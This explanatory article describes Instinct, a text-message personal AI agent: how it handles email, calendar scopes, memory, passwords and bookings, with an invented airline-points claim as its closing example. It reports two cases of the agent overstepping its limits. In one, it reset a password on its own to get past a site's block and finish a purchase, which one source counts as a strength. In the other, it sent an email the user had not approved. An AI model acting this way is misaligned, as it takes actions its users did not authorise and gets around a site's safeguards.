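# How Instinct's text-message agent handles email, calendars and bookings

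## What Instinct is and how a text message becomes an action

Instinct is a personal AI assistant that people use by texting, calling or emailing it. It can read a user's mail, add events to a calendar, fill in forms on websites, buy things and make phone calls. Spear Street Technology, Inc., a San Francisco startup led by its founder, Noah Shinn, runs the service and does business as Instinct. The assistant spread by invitation through venture-capital circles in the summer of 2026, and by the end of September investors valued the company at $10 billion.

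A new user has no main app to learn. *Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026) lists iMessage, WhatsApp and email as the ways to reach the assistant. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, wrote to it through WhatsApp "as if I'm asking a friend". Users can also send voice notes or call the agent, and it can call them. In an interview on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, released on September 28, 2026, Shinn gave the example of a user who must sign a document by three o'clock and gets a call from the agent at five to three. The Chinese technology site Huxiu translated the interview (虎嗅网, *对话Instinct创始人*, 2026).

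Users talk to Instinct through ordinary messaging, but Shinn's statement in that interview that it has no app of its own is a little too strong. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last revised on August 26, includes "related Mac OS and mobile applications" among the services, and there is a settings page on the web. The policy does not explain what those applications do. Product Hunt's *Instinct* listing names the user's screen, audio and location among the things Instinct can connect to. A service normally needs a program on the user's own device to see a screen, so that may be part of the applications' purpose.

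### Chatbots and agents

Unlike a chatbot, which only responds, an agent carries out the task. In Bhatia's example, a chatbot will draft an email, while an agent can find the relevant information, write the email and send it.

A chatbot and an agent differ less technically than in practice, and the same language model can power both. The model takes in text (and often images or sound) and produces more text. A plain chatbot shows that text to the user and stops. In an agent, the developer also gives the model a list of tools, such as "search this inbox" or "click here", and a fixed format for calling them. When the model's output matches that format, ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output.

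A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent's mistaken command may already have sent an email or paid for a ticket. The boundary between chatbots and agents is also shifting. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, counts roughly a dozen prominent competing agent products, including Meta's Muse and agentic versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Siri. These four come from companies that also offer conventional assistants.

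### From the message to the result

Instinct does not appear to have published a technical paper or any description of its architecture, so the working loop described here is a reconstruction based on the way agents of this type generally work. The company's statements and users' accounts confirm several of the steps for Instinct.

Fintech Brainfood's *You know that thing we did?* describes asking Instinct to book a family Sunday lunch at a local pub. The agent found the pub, filled in its slightly odd web form and made the booking. A few days later the writer asked it to move "that thing we did" back by 90 minutes, without naming the pub or the day, and the agent worked out which booking the message was about.

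The loop starts when the message reaches Instinct's servers from the phone network or the messaging service. The software uses the sender's number or messaging account to identify the user and determine which accounts and history apply.

Next the agent gathers context. A language model has no running awareness of a user's life. For each job it works from what it learned in training and from whatever text the surrounding software puts in front of it: the recent conversation, saved facts about the user, perhaps a few emails or calendar entries. The follow-up message about the pub makes no sense without the earlier booking, so the software must have retrieved some record of it. (How Instinct keeps such records, and what a user permits it to read, is the subject of the next section.)

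The agent then plans by breaking a short request into an ordered set of smaller jobs. In Shinn's example, a user sends a voice message saying they need to be in New York tonight. According to the reporter 龙's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*, Instinct works out where the user is, applies their preferences for airline, seat and credit card, and books the flight. It then arranges the hotel, the airport cars and the calendar entry. The order matters because the car booking depends on the landing time. This is a founder describing his product at its best, so the example shows what the company intends the planning step to do, not how often it succeeds.

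For each job the agent needs a tool, and there are four main ones.

| Tool | What the agent does with it | When it suits the job |
|---|---|---|
| Connected account (an existing service, such as Gmail, that the user has let Instinct read or change) | Requests or changes data through the service's own programming interface | Mail, calendar entries, documents |
| Browser on Instinct's cloud computer | Opens pages, types, clicks | Shops, booking forms, account settings |
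| Phone line | Calls a business or the user | Places that take no online bookings; urgent matters |
| Email | Writes to people and companies | Requests that need a written reply |

The first two work quite differently. A programming interface is a set of precise requests that one company's software can make of another's. If the agent asks Google Calendar for Sunday's events, it gets a list. Instinct's policy lists Gmail and Google's Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks as services it can reach this way. A village pub has no such interface, so the agent has to use the pub's website as a customer would. Dotson quotes the company's line that Instinct can "use devices the same way humans do" and takes it to mean that the system relies on computer use, in which a model receives a picture or text version of the page and chooses one action, such as typing a name into a box. The software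 performs the action and returns the changed page, and the model chooses again. Computer use is slower than a programming interface and more easily disrupted, for example by a redesigned form or an unexpected pop-up, but it lets the agent do most of what a person can do on a website.

From this point on, the agent alternates between acting and checking the result. To cancel a forgotten subscription, Shinn said, the agent opens the company's site and signs in. If the site requires a one-time code (sent to prove that the person signing in controls the account), the agent fetches it from the user's inbox, enters it and continues to the cancellation. The request for a code appears only after the sign-in, so the agent can't plan every step in advance and has to read each result before choosing the next one. Shinn also said that a separate gatekeeping system can stop an action or ask the user to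 confirm it before it takes effect, a safeguard covered in later sections.

The last check is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Clicking "Confirm" does not prove that the pub has reserved a table. A confirmation page is better evidence, and a confirmation email is better still. Instinct has not said publicly which of these its agent looks for before it treats a job as done.

Finally, the agent reports back in the same conversation. In Shinn's subscription example, the user sees only a message that the subscriptions are gone and the month's saving is $2,000, with none of the intermediate steps. Bhatia's screenshots show a flight update in WhatsApp with the boarding pass attached. Short reports are much of the appeal, but the user has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

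### Work that starts without a message

The same loop can begin without a message from the user. Proton, which sells private email and its own AI assistant, uses the term "proactive AI" in its blog post *What is proactive AI* (2026) for systems that act without a prompt, and gives Instinct and Muse as its examples.

Some of this work runs on a schedule. Bhatia gets a summary of important emails every morning before work, and one covered an insurance renewal, upcoming bills and a parcel on its way. Neely gets a daily brief of world news. Other jobs run when something changes. Bhatia asked Instinct to watch flight prices and report when they dropped. Neely shared a location and gets alerts about commute disruptions, which took some extra setup with a data service from the local transport agency.

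A scheduled job needs only a timer that starts the loop at a set hour. To detect a change, the agent's software usually either checks at intervals or receives a notice from the other service. Gmail and Google Calendar both offer such notices to outside software, but an airline's public fare page generally does not, so a price watch has to check the page repeatedly. There is no public information on which method Instinct uses for each job.

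In most of these cases the user had asked for the work once, and the agent then repeated it. Neely describes this as "Set it up once and let it run." There is some evidence that the agent also does things nobody has requested. Neely says it makes suggestions based on what it has learned about him, some obvious and others surprising. Heath (2026), in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing*, noticed that it researches a new user's background during setup. Shinn wants the agent to do much more on its own. In 虎嗅网's translation, he looks forward to users setting a goal, such as taking half an hour off a marathon time in four months, and leaving the agent to coordinate their training, food, sleep and shopping.

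### The models and the computing behind them

Instinct has not said publicly which language models it uses. In August 2026, Heath wrote in the newsletter *Sources* that it "seems to be orchestrating" ready-made models, with some fine-tuning of its own and a set of tools added. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. Heath was judging from outside the company, but Instinct's own policy supports this assessment. In it, Instinct refers to third-party AI model providers that process user data on its behalf, and says it uses some user information to "evaluate, fine-tune, and train" the models behind its products, though not information that comes directly from Google Workspace.

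Frontier developers charge for inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer, by the amount of text processed. In the podcast interview, Shinn argued that an agent that runs around the clock would cost too much to give away if every step went to a frontier model at those prices. Instinct therefore built its own inference system, which mixes different kinds of inference, distributes work among models and processes background jobs in batches. Most likely, demanding steps go to strong models and routine ones, such as deciding whether an email is a newsletter, go to cheaper models. Customised inference also usually requires control over the model itself, which suggests that Instinct runs at least some models on computing capacity it manages. Shinn did not state either point explicitly.

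Batching means collecting jobs that can wait and running them together when the machines are less busy. Someone who has just sent a text expects a reply within seconds, so the operator must keep processors free for incoming texts, and these are partly idle the rest of the time. A scan of tomorrow's calendar can run at any point in the night, so the operator can batch it with thousands of other such jobs. By 龙's account, Shinn said that separating the two kinds of work produces three to eight times as much output from the same hardware, with performance close to that of a frontier model such as Claude Opus 5. He offered no test results, and the comparison with Opus 5 does not mean that Instinct runs on it.

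The savings matter because background work is so heavy. A chatbot computes only when somebody writes to it, but a proactive agent may start at six in the morning for a user who gets up at seven, and go through mail and appointments even on days when nothing needs doing. Shinn expects more than 90% of the text that such agents process to be background work that users never see, and total computing needs to be 100 to 1,000 times those of passive AI. If background work were exactly 90% of the total, it would multiply the visible work only tenfold, so the rest of the increase would have to come from a background share nearer 99%, or from visible tasks that are far heavier than a chat reply. The second is plausible, given how many pages an agent may read to book one lunch. These are forecasts from a founder who was raising money to buy computing power, and it is more certain that computing needs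 will rise than by how much.

### The company

Shinn was a research scientist at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service AI, before starting Instinct. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026), he founded the company in 2025 and was 23 when the product shipped. Vellum, a software vendor, cites a *Forbes* report that Shinn registered the company in California in April 2026. Both dates can be right, since a founder can start work before registering the company in a state. The first users were about 200 friends and relatives. Each user could invite five more people, and Shinn said he had seen an invitation code on eBay for around $300.

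In August 2026, Instinct raised $250 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in a round co-led by Index Ventures and Benchmark. On September 28, it announced another $1 billion from Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue at a $10 billion valuation. This brought its total funding to about $1.35 billion, though it had not disclosed any revenue.

The service ran short of computing power between the two announcements, as The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported in September. Shinn told the podcast that new capacity takes months to arrive, while the number of users was growing by about 10% a day. At that rate the number doubles in roughly a week, so the company has to order capacity for a user base it expects to be many times larger. Shinn said the problem took up about 40% of his thinking time.

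The shortage also at least partly explains why Instinct required invitations. Its Product Hunt listing describes an invite-only early access period "while the team scales compute". Neely found the service free and invite-only on September 18, and on October 1 虎嗅网 still said users needed an invitation code. It is unclear whether new users needed one in December 2026, or whether the service was still free. Shinn has told reporters that he does not want to charge users at all and plans to earn commissions from businesses instead.

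## Connecting accounts and what the agent remembers

A new user first decides which accounts to connect. With none connected, Instinct can still research a question, phone a pub or rewrite an email that the user pastes into the chat. But it can't warn the user about an insurance renewal in a mailbox it can't open. Under Instinct's privacy policy, users may withhold information, but some features may then be unavailable.

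In the podcast interview, which 虎嗅网 republished in Chinese from the WeChat account Z Finance, Shinn said ordinary users typically take two to three weeks to connect a bank card, a mailbox or a full calendar. Shinn also said about 80% of those who link at least one and benefit from it stay long term. Both figures are uncertain. If the user base grew by 10% a day for three weeks, about 86% of users at the end had joined during those weeks, and most had not had time to show whether they would link an account or stay. People who link a bank card were also probably happy with the agent already, so linking an account may be more a sign of trust than a reason for staying.

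Google accounts are the easiest to connect. In Creator Economy's newsletter comparison, *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*, the writer connected Google with one tap on a link that Instinct had texted. Neely noted that other agents had required several third-party integrations to do the same. For sites without such a link, the user can give Instinct a username and password, and the agent signs in through the browser on its cloud computer.

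The user can also supply a payment card, share a precise location and switch on audio. Shinn described people linking a bank account so the agent can go through their transactions, and others scanning their wardrobe, face and figure so it can show them wearing an outfit before they buy it. These options differ widely in how much access they give the agent and how easily the user can withdraw it.

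### Access tokens and scopes

Users connect Google without giving Instinct their Google password. Links of this kind open a page on Google's own site, where the user signs in. Google then shows a consent screen that names the app and lists the permissions it requests, such as reading mail or editing events. If the user agrees, Google issues the app an access token, a revocable digital key to that account. The app sends the token with every request, and Google checks the request against the approved permissions before answering.

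Google's access tokens normally expire after about an hour. An app that works while its user sleeps also needs a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again. Instinct sends digests before people get up, so it almost certainly has one. Refresh tokens are also why a connection made with one tap in September may still be open in December. Creator Economy's writer checked the Google account page that lists these connections and found more than 80 apps.

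Google calls each permission on the list a scope, which it defines for developers as a string of text that identifies the Google product, the kind of data and the level of access. An app whose token covers only reading a calendar cannot add an event, even if the user or the agent asks it to. According to Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, a help page for software that links business tools, the function for noticing new events can run on read-only access, but the function for creating an event requires the scope for full control of the calendar. Google has a narrower scope for editing events, so Okta seems to ask for more access than creating an event needs. The developer chooses which scopes to request, and the user can only accept or refuse them.

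### What a Google link opens

Instinct's policy of August 26, 2026 states that when a user links Google Workspace, the company receives data from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. It also receives metadata, such as who sent a message and when. Because Drive is included, someone who links Google to get a morning email summary may also be giving Instinct access to scanned passports, tax spreadsheets and family photographs.

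Instinct does not name the scopes behind that list. Google's Gmail and Calendar documentation lists the main scopes Instinct could choose from, with their levels of access and English wording.

| Scope | What the app can read | What the app can do |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the text | Nothing further |
| gmail.readonly | All messages and settings | Nothing further |
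| gmail.send | Nothing | Send email as the user |
| gmail.compose | Drafts | Write drafts and send email |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Write, send, label and bin email, but not delete it permanently on the spot |
| calendar.freebusy | When the user is free or busy | Nothing further |
| calendar.events.readonly | Events on all calendars | Nothing further |
| calendar.events | Events on all calendars | Add, change and delete events |
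| calendar | Everything on all calendars | Edit, share and permanently delete whole calendars |

Gmail has no general scope that lets an app write drafts but not send them. To save a draft in the user's mailbox, an app needs gmail.compose or a broader scope, and either one also lets it send email. So if an agent drafts a reply and waits for the user's approval, only the agent's own software prevents it from sending the email without that approval.

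Software that can read a mailbox can often get into other accounts too, because password-reset links and one-time codes arrive by email. Shinn's example of cancelling forgotten subscriptions depends on this access. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, passes on a report from the investor Anish Acharya that Instinct reset a password by itself to complete a purchase after a site had blocked it. Zeeb writes for Vellum, which sells a rival assistant, but counts this among Instinct's strengths.

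Google's *Restricted Scopes* places the scopes for reading mail in Google's most tightly controlled class, along with full access to Drive. A company that stores such data on its servers must go through a security assessment. The scope that only sends mail is in a lower class. This ranking reasonably measures how much private data an app can see, but it is less helpful for judging an agent, because one email to the wrong person can do more damage than a year of only reading mail. The security assessment also doesn't test whether an agent makes sensible decisions.

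Calendar scopes are more fine-grained. Cronofy, a scheduling service, offers companies a free/busy mode that requests only a person's list of calendars and the times they are busy. An app with editing rights can affect other people, because it can add a guest to an event and have Google email them an invitation.

Instinct reads, writes and sends mail for its users and adds entries to their calendars. It must therefore have a scope for editing calendar events and, for Gmail, either gmail.modify, full access, or a combination of narrower scopes that covers reading and sending.

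Google lets users grant only some of this access. Its *How to handle granular permissions* tells developers that a user may accept Calendar and refuse Gmail, and that they should design their apps to handle this. Instinct's policy describes the Google link as one package, and the company has not said what the agent does if the user leaves a box unticked. The agent might work with the access it has, or it might keep asking for the rest. A user can find out by unticking boxes on the consent screen. The user can choose only among the scopes shown there, so if Instinct requests gmail.modify, the user cannot replace it with read-only access.

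Shinn has described much finer controls for sharing between users. In what he calls a trust network, a couple's agents could exchange almost everything, while a colleague's agent could see only free times and the few emails about a shared project. Users could withdraw these permissions. Instinct does not appear to have announced comparable controls over what the company itself receives from a linked Google account.

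### Why a shared password is broader

A password has no scopes, so whoever holds it can usually do whatever the account's owner can, including changing the delivery address or the password itself.

The test in Creator Economy shows how a user who has given the agent access through a token can end up also giving it a password during a single task. The writer had linked Google, and Instinct searched the writer's email for ways to save money. It suggested cancelling a Google AI subscription that cost more than $1,000 a year, and it found in Google's terms that turning off automatic renewal would not end the trial early. To cancel it, Instinct asked for a two-factor code. When that failed, it asked the writer to enter the Google password in its "vault", a store for sensitive information, and then completed the cancellation.

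The token probably didn't help because none of the Gmail or Calendar scopes covers billing. The agent had to sign in to Google's website with a password, as a customer would. But the password also opens parts of the account unrelated to the subscription, such as security settings and any saved passwords. A thief who obtained the password would still need a code to sign in, but users give the agent those codes.

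Withdrawing a password is also harder than revoking a token. A user can revoke a token on Google's connections page without affecting anything else. To withdraw a shared password, the user has to change it on that site and anywhere else they used it. Browsers that are already signed in may stay signed in, because some sites do not end open sessions when the password changes. This is a concern with Instinct because, by Zeeb's account, its cloud computer runs continuously and keeps cached credentials between jobs.

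The vault may reduce the risk, but how much is unclear. Zeeb found that Instinct's terms of service exclude vault contents from model training. The company does not appear to have explained how it encrypts them, or whether the language model ever receives a password as readable text. In a careful design, ordinary software would type the password into the login form, and the model would receive only confirmation that the sign-in had worked. Creator Economy's writer remained uneasy even after the successful cancellation, and would trust Instinct with errands such as booking movie tickets but not much more.

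### Screens, sound and location

The Mac and mobile apps may give Instinct access to the device itself as well as to particular accounts. Zeeb reports that the terms cover screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard input from the user's device. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, also mentions screen recordings and keyboard input. A screen capture shows whatever is open on the screen, such as a bank statement or a friend's message, even if the user hasn't connected the account it comes from.

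Instinct's privacy policy mentions keystrokes, clicks and cursor positions only as data about how people use the company's own services, which could mean no more than ordinary website analytics. The terms are broader and allow Instinct to capture a screen. Companies often write terms to cover features they may add later, so the wording doesn't show how often Instinct captures a screen, or whether it captures anything outside a job the user has asked for.

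On a Mac, a program normally cannot record the screen or use the microphone until the user allows it in the system settings, and the user can withdraw that permission there. Instinct cannot see the screen of someone who only texts it and never installs an app.

Users also choose whether to share their precise location with Instinct. Continuous sharing makes sense for a trip with changing plans. For a single request, typing a street name into the chat works just as well, and even a commute alert may need only the usual route and the time the user leaves home.

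### What the agent remembers

Everything Instinct seems to remember is information that its software saved earlier and gave to the language model again. The company has not described this system in any detail. According to user reports, it draws on the conversation, facts about the user and copies of their email.

The conversation is a single thread, with no separate folders for different projects. Zeeb cites an early user, Sheel Mohnot, who counted 677 messages in five days. At that rate, the thread would reach nearly 50,000 messages in a year, far too many for the software to include with every request. Agents of this kind usually pass the latest messages to the model in full, and search or summarise the older ones. A search like that would explain how Instinct could recognise "that thing we did" as a pub lunch it had booked days earlier.

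Saved facts are shorter and last longer. Typically, the software has a model pick out details worth keeping from the conversation, such as a preference for aisle seats, and stores them as notes. When a later job involves a flight, the software adds the relevant notes to the request. The New York request in Shinn's example can be so short because the traveller's preferences are already on file.

Standing instructions, the lasting rules that users give in conversation, probably work in the same way. Bhatia told Instinct to always ask for permission, but such a rule can affect a later job only if the software retrieves it in time. Notes can also go out of date, so an agent with last year's office address on file may send a car there.

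Some facts come from outside the conversation. Heath noticed that the agent researches a new user's background during setup. Its sources are unclear, but a name, phone number and email address are enough to find many people's employers and public profiles. The research can help the agent suggest something useful on the first day, but if the user has a common name, it could also add facts about somebody else to the notes.

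Stored mail is probably the largest part of the agent's memory for anyone who links Gmail. Zeeb reports that another early user, Claire Vo, found the full text of messages in the data she exported from Instinct. The company therefore keeps copies of at least some mail, rather than looking up every message in Gmail when it needs it.

Any app with reading access can use Gmail's own search function, so Instinct must have other reasons for copying emails. Speed is a likely one, because an agent that scans mail in the background would otherwise have to request the same messages from Google repeatedly. Copies also allow search by meaning. In a common method, a model converts each passage of text into a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists. A search for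 "when does the plumber come" can then find an email that mentions only an engineer's visit on Thursday. Instinct has not said whether it uses this method.

Because the agent can search old email, it can handle requests about past events without the user having to explain much. Bhatia asked it to contact airlines and claim points missing from earlier flights. An agent with access to the mailbox can take the dates and ticket numbers from the booking confirmations, so the user doesn't have to find them.

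Suggestions depend even more on stored information, because the agent has no question from the user to guide its search. Instinct could suggest cancelling the Google AI subscription only after going through mail about it. The company says in its policy that it bases personalised suggestions on the context of a user's interactions and their "prior experience with the Services", and that it also uses Google Workspace data for personalisation.

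Neely found the memory and recall "particularly impressive", but nobody appears to have published a test of how often the agent recalls the wrong detail or misses one it should have found. There is also a reason to think about memory before linking a mailbox and not afterwards: the copies can stay on Instinct's systems after the user disconnects Gmail. (Deletion has a section of its own.)

### The least access each job needs

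Few tasks need everything that Instinct can connect to. The table below lists the least access each common task needs. It is inferred from how Gmail, Google Calendar and booking sites work and is not guidance from Instinct, whose Google link may not allow every combination. When it doesn't, a user can often do without the link, for example by forwarding a single email to the agent, which 虎嗅网 lists as one way to give it work.

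| Task | Least access needed (reasoned, not confirmed by Instinct) | What the user can leave closed |
|---|---|---|
| Morning digest | gmail.readonly, or gmail.metadata if senders and subject lines are enough; calendar.events.readonly to include the day's appointments | Sending mail, editing events, Drive, all passwords |
| Drafting replies | None if the user forwards or pastes the email and copies the reply back; gmail.readonly plus gmail.compose for drafts inside Gmail, which also permits sending | Calendar, Drive, all passwords |
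| Scheduling | calendar.freebusy to find a time; calendar.events to add the entry, unless the user adds it or accepts an emailed invitation | The mailbox, if the user passes on the other person's replies; Drive |
| Restaurant booking | A name, phone number, party size and time, typed into the chat; a card only if the restaurant requires one | Mail, calendar, Drive, continuous location |
| Travel purchase | Traveller's details, dates, a spending limit and a payment card, preferably one with a low limit; a frequent-flyer number if wanted | The mailbox and the airline password, if the site sells to guests; Drive |

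## Delegating email

Email jobs differ in how much harm a mistake can do and how soon the user would notice it. If the agent leaves a message out of a summary, the mailbox stays as it was, but nobody can recall a reply that went to the wrong person. The jobs below run roughly from least to most risky. Instinct has no fixed commands, so the sample texts only illustrate what a user might write.

### The morning digest

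To get a digest, the user texts something like "Every morning at seven, tell me which emails need me today." At seven, the agent's software collects the messages that arrived since the last digest, and a language model picks out and shortens the ones that matter. The agent changes nothing in the mailbox. The user gets a short list in the chat, like the one Bhatia received with the insurance renewal.

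The typical error is a missed message, which is hard to spot because the digest gives no sign that anything was left out. If ten emails a week matter to someone and the agent catches 98% of them, it will miss about ten a year. In *Blame My AI Agent*, a column about email agents in general, Siegler (2026) expects "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse.

People miss emails too. Before Instinct took over, Bhatia was planning a wedding alongside work and wasn't getting around to many important messages. Siegler cleared his inbox every day mostly by snoozing messages, and probably spent more time managing email than answering it. For people like them, a digest with a few gaps may still be an improvement. A user can check how much the digest misses by asking the agent to add the sender and subject of every message it left out, then skimming that list for the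 first couple of weeks.

A digest can also include the right message but misstate it. "We will collect £84 on the 12th" might become "Pay £84 by the 12th", and the user pays twice. Instinct's privacy policy lists a summary of an email from a healthcare provider among its examples. The company also warns users there not to rely on the assistant for medical, legal or financial judgment, so anyone who gets such a summary should open the original.

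### Searching old mail

A user starts a search by asking a question, such as "When does the boiler warranty run out?" The agent reads what it finds and replies with the date. It doesn't write any email here either, but the user is more likely to act on the answer immediately.

The agent makes two main kinds of error. It may find a real email that is out of date, such as the original warranty instead of the extension bought a year later. Or it may report that no such email exists when it has only failed to find one. When outside software searches Gmail, the search skips the spam folder and the bin unless the developer includes them, and a search based on the words in the question may miss an invoice that exists only as a scanned attachment.

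The model may also fill a gap with a plausible guess, such as a two-year warranty because most boilers have one. Asking for the sender, date and subject of the email behind the answer helps with all of these problems except a message the model never found. The user can then open the email in Gmail, which is faster than searching for it.

### Sorting and archiving

Sorting is the first job in which the agent changes the mailbox. A user might text, "Archive all the newsletters I haven't opened this year." The agent has to read at least the senders and subjects, decide which messages are newsletters, and change their labels. It then reports back, perhaps with a count.

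Instinct's Product Hunt listing includes "inbox cleanup" among the agent's jobs, and Neely has it manage his inbox, but it is unclear from either account whether cleaning up means labelling, archiving or deleting messages. The difference matters because Gmail keeps archived messages in the account but permanently deletes messages in the bin after 30 days. Archived messages still come up in searches, and a new reply returns the conversation to the inbox.

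Even a small error rate matters when the agent handles thousands of messages. If it archives 4,000 and misjudges 1% of them, 40 emails the user wanted to see leave the inbox. They are still in the archive, but the user may not know to look for them until someone asks about, for example, an unpaid bill.

According to Microsoft, Copilot, the assistant built into its Outlook email program, shows "Confirm" and "Cancel" buttons when a typed command affects more than five emails, and acts on five or fewer without asking. Instinct does not appear to have published a similar limit. A cautious user can add a check by having the agent label the messages, for example "to archive", and reviewing them in Gmail before telling it to go ahead.

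### Drafting a reply

To get a draft, the user might text "Tell Priya I can do the talk, but not before the 14th." The agent reads Priya's email and the earlier messages in the conversation, and perhaps some of the user's other replies to learn their style. It writes the reply and shows it to the user. Bhatia worked on replies this way in WhatsApp and hardly needed to open Gmail.

The main thing to check a draft for is made-up details. Polite refusals usually include a reason, so a model may invent one, such as "I'm travelling that week", when the user never mentioned a trip. These additions are easy to overlook because they sound like something the user would write. It helps to check every factual statement in the draft against the original request or Priya's email.

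A wrong tone is easier for the user to notice. The agent may write to a close friend as if to a customer, or apologise at length for a delay that nobody minded. It has less evidence of the right tone when the user and the recipient mostly talk by phone or in person. A text such as "Shorter, and no apology" is generally enough to fix the tone.

A draft in a chat window may also leave out details that an email program would show, such as who is copied in, the attachments and the older messages quoted underneath. If Priya's assistant and two organisers are on the thread, the user may approve a friendly note to Priya without realising that four people will get it. The user can ask for a draft saved in Gmail, which shows all of this, or have the agent list every recipient along with the text.

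### Sending it

When the user texts "Send it," the agent needs each recipient's exact address, the subject, the text and the identifiers that attach the reply to the right conversation. Gmail puts a copy in the Sent folder, and the agent confirms in the chat. The copy is better evidence than the confirmation because it shows exactly what was sent and to whom.

Even an ordinary request can lead the agent to send an email to the wrong person or address. "Tell Sam" is ambiguous if the user knows two Sams, and a colleague's old address may still appear in the mailbox more often than the new one. On a group thread, the agent also has to choose between replying to one person and replying to all. The user often learns of such an error only when someone sends a puzzled reply or nobody replies.

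Gmail's undo button is little help because it only holds back messages sent from Gmail's own apps, for up to 30 seconds. A message sent through the programming interface leaves at once. The user therefore needs to word an approval carefully, since "looks good" could mean that the text is fine or that the agent should send it now. Instinct sent a reply to a company's PR representative when Bhatia had approved neither the text nor the sending, as the later section on approvals describes.

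An agent's safest emails are those to its own user, because no one else sees its mistakes. In the Chinese version of the podcast interview that Huxiu republished, Shinn's agent calls about the unsigned contract and offers to email Shinn a reminder that would move it to the top of the inbox.

### Pursuing a matter over several messages

Some jobs take days or weeks because a company has to answer. Bhatia had Instinct contact airlines and customer support and collect quotes from several insurers. BriefTea's *New AI app Instinct handles life admin by texting a phone number* (2026), a brief summary of a *Sydney Morning Herald* article, also mentions chasing refunds.

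The user's first text can be as short as "Get my money back for the broken kettle." The agent needs the receipt, the shop's returns policy and an account of what went wrong, which only the user may be able to give. It then writes to the shop, reads the answer and writes again. It also has to keep a record of the reference number, what each side has said and the date by which it should chase a reply. It should contact the user when the shop makes an offer or asks something the agent can't answer.

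An early error can affect the whole exchange. If the agent's first message gives the wrong purchase date, the shop may refuse the refund because of it, and the agent may then argue from the same wrong date. The agent can also drop a case without telling anyone, or open a second case because it didn't recognise that a reply from a different address belonged to the first.

The agent also negotiates, unlike in the simpler jobs. For example, a shop may offer a voucher worth more than the refund. The voucher is useful only if the user shops there, and accepting it may end the claim. It is better to settle this in the first text, for instance with "Refund only, and ask me before you accept anything else."

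### The user's address or the agent's own

Until September 2026, users who wanted Instinct to handle email typically linked their own mailbox. Around September 9, the company introduced a separate address for the agent. According to the available descriptions, which are second-hand, the address is for opening accounts, contacting businesses and handling support requests. Later that month, Shinn confirmed in the podcast interview that the agent has its own mailbox and said users can write to it as they would to a colleague.

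Meta's Muse has a similar feature. Bell (2026), in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, says its advantage is that users can give the agent specific messages without handing over the entire inbox. Instinct users, too, can forward a message instead of linking Gmail.

The comparison below is based mostly on how email works in general. Instinct does not appear to have published the details, including which sender name a recipient sees.

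| | From the user's mailbox | From the agent's own address |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient sees | The user's usual name and address, with nothing to show that software wrote the message | An unfamiliar address, though the text may name the user |
| Where replies arrive | In the user's inbox, where the user can read them too | In the agent's mailbox |
| What the agent can read | As much of the mailbox as the user's permissions allow | Only what people send or forward to it |
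| Where password resets for new accounts go | To the user | To the agent |

The separate address receives sign-up confirmations, one-time codes for new accounts, support messages and most of the resulting marketing, which keeps them out of the user's inbox. It protects the user's own mail only if Gmail stays unlinked, because linking Gmail gives Instinct access to both.

When the agent writes from its own address, the user's inbox stays tidier, but the user may see only the agent's summary instead of the whole exchange, which they could read if it wrote from Gmail. Asking the agent to copy the user on every message restores the record but brings back some of the clutter.

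Recipients may also be more reluctant to respond. A support desk often identifies customers by the email address on file and may refuse to discuss an account with anyone else. A friend might mistake a message from an unknown address for a scam. Writing from the user's mailbox avoids both problems, but the recipient may then believe the user wrote every word.

It is less clear who holds an account that the agent opens with its own address. If the agent signed up in the user's name, the user is probably the legal holder, but this depends on each site's terms. In practice, whoever controls the mailbox can reset the password, and Instinct runs the mailbox. If the address stopped working, the user could be locked out of an account containing a paid booking or store credit. Instinct's privacy policy of August 26 predates the address and does not cover the question.

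This hardly matters for a one-off enquiry, but when the agent opens an account worth keeping, such as one with an energy supplier, the user should soon change the contact email to their own address and set a new password.

### A claim for missing airline points

Bhatia does not describe how Instinct handled the claims for missing points, or whether the airlines granted them. The following case illustrates what such a claim involves. The traveller, the airline, its rules and all the figures are invented.

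Ana flew from Madrid to Toronto with Northway Air on October 3. On October 20 she texts, "My points for the Toronto flight never showed up. Can you claim them?" She has linked Gmail and is a member of Northway's points scheme.

To identify the flight, the agent first searches her mail for Northway and Toronto. It finds the booking confirmation, which contains the flight number, booking reference and ticket number. It also finds her membership number in an old points statement. The confirmation doesn't include that number, which probably explains the missing points. If she had flown to Toronto twice this year, the agent would need to ask which trip she meant.

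The agent then checks the rules on Northway's website. Members can claim from seven days to six months after a flight, so Ana is in time. The scheme gives one point per mile on full fares and half a point on discounted ones. Her receipt shows a discounted fare, and the distance is about 3,800 miles, so she should get about 1,900 points. The agent needs this figure to check whether the answer it receives is correct.

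Northway accepts claims by email, but only from the address on the member's account, so the agent uses Ana's Gmail instead of its own address. It shows her a draft with the flight, the date, her membership and ticket numbers, and her name as it appears on the ticket. The draft leaves out her passport number, which is also in her mailbox, because Northway doesn't need it. She checks the recipient and replies "Send it."

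An automatic reply with a case number arrives within minutes. The agent saves the number and sets a reminder for November 3. The reply shows only that Northway has received the claim, so it would be false for the agent to tell the user, "Your points are on the way."

On October 27 a member of Northway's staff asks for the boarding pass. The agent finds one in Ana's mail, but it is for the flight home on October 11. The outbound pass was only on her phone. Sending the wrong pass would lose another week, so the agent texts Ana. She sends a screenshot, and the agent forwards it under the same case number.

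Northway answers on November 2 that it has credited 950 points, half of what the agent had worked out. The agent tells Ana about the difference and, with her approval, writes back with the fare type from the receipt and the rule from the website. On November 9 Northway apologises and adds the other 950.

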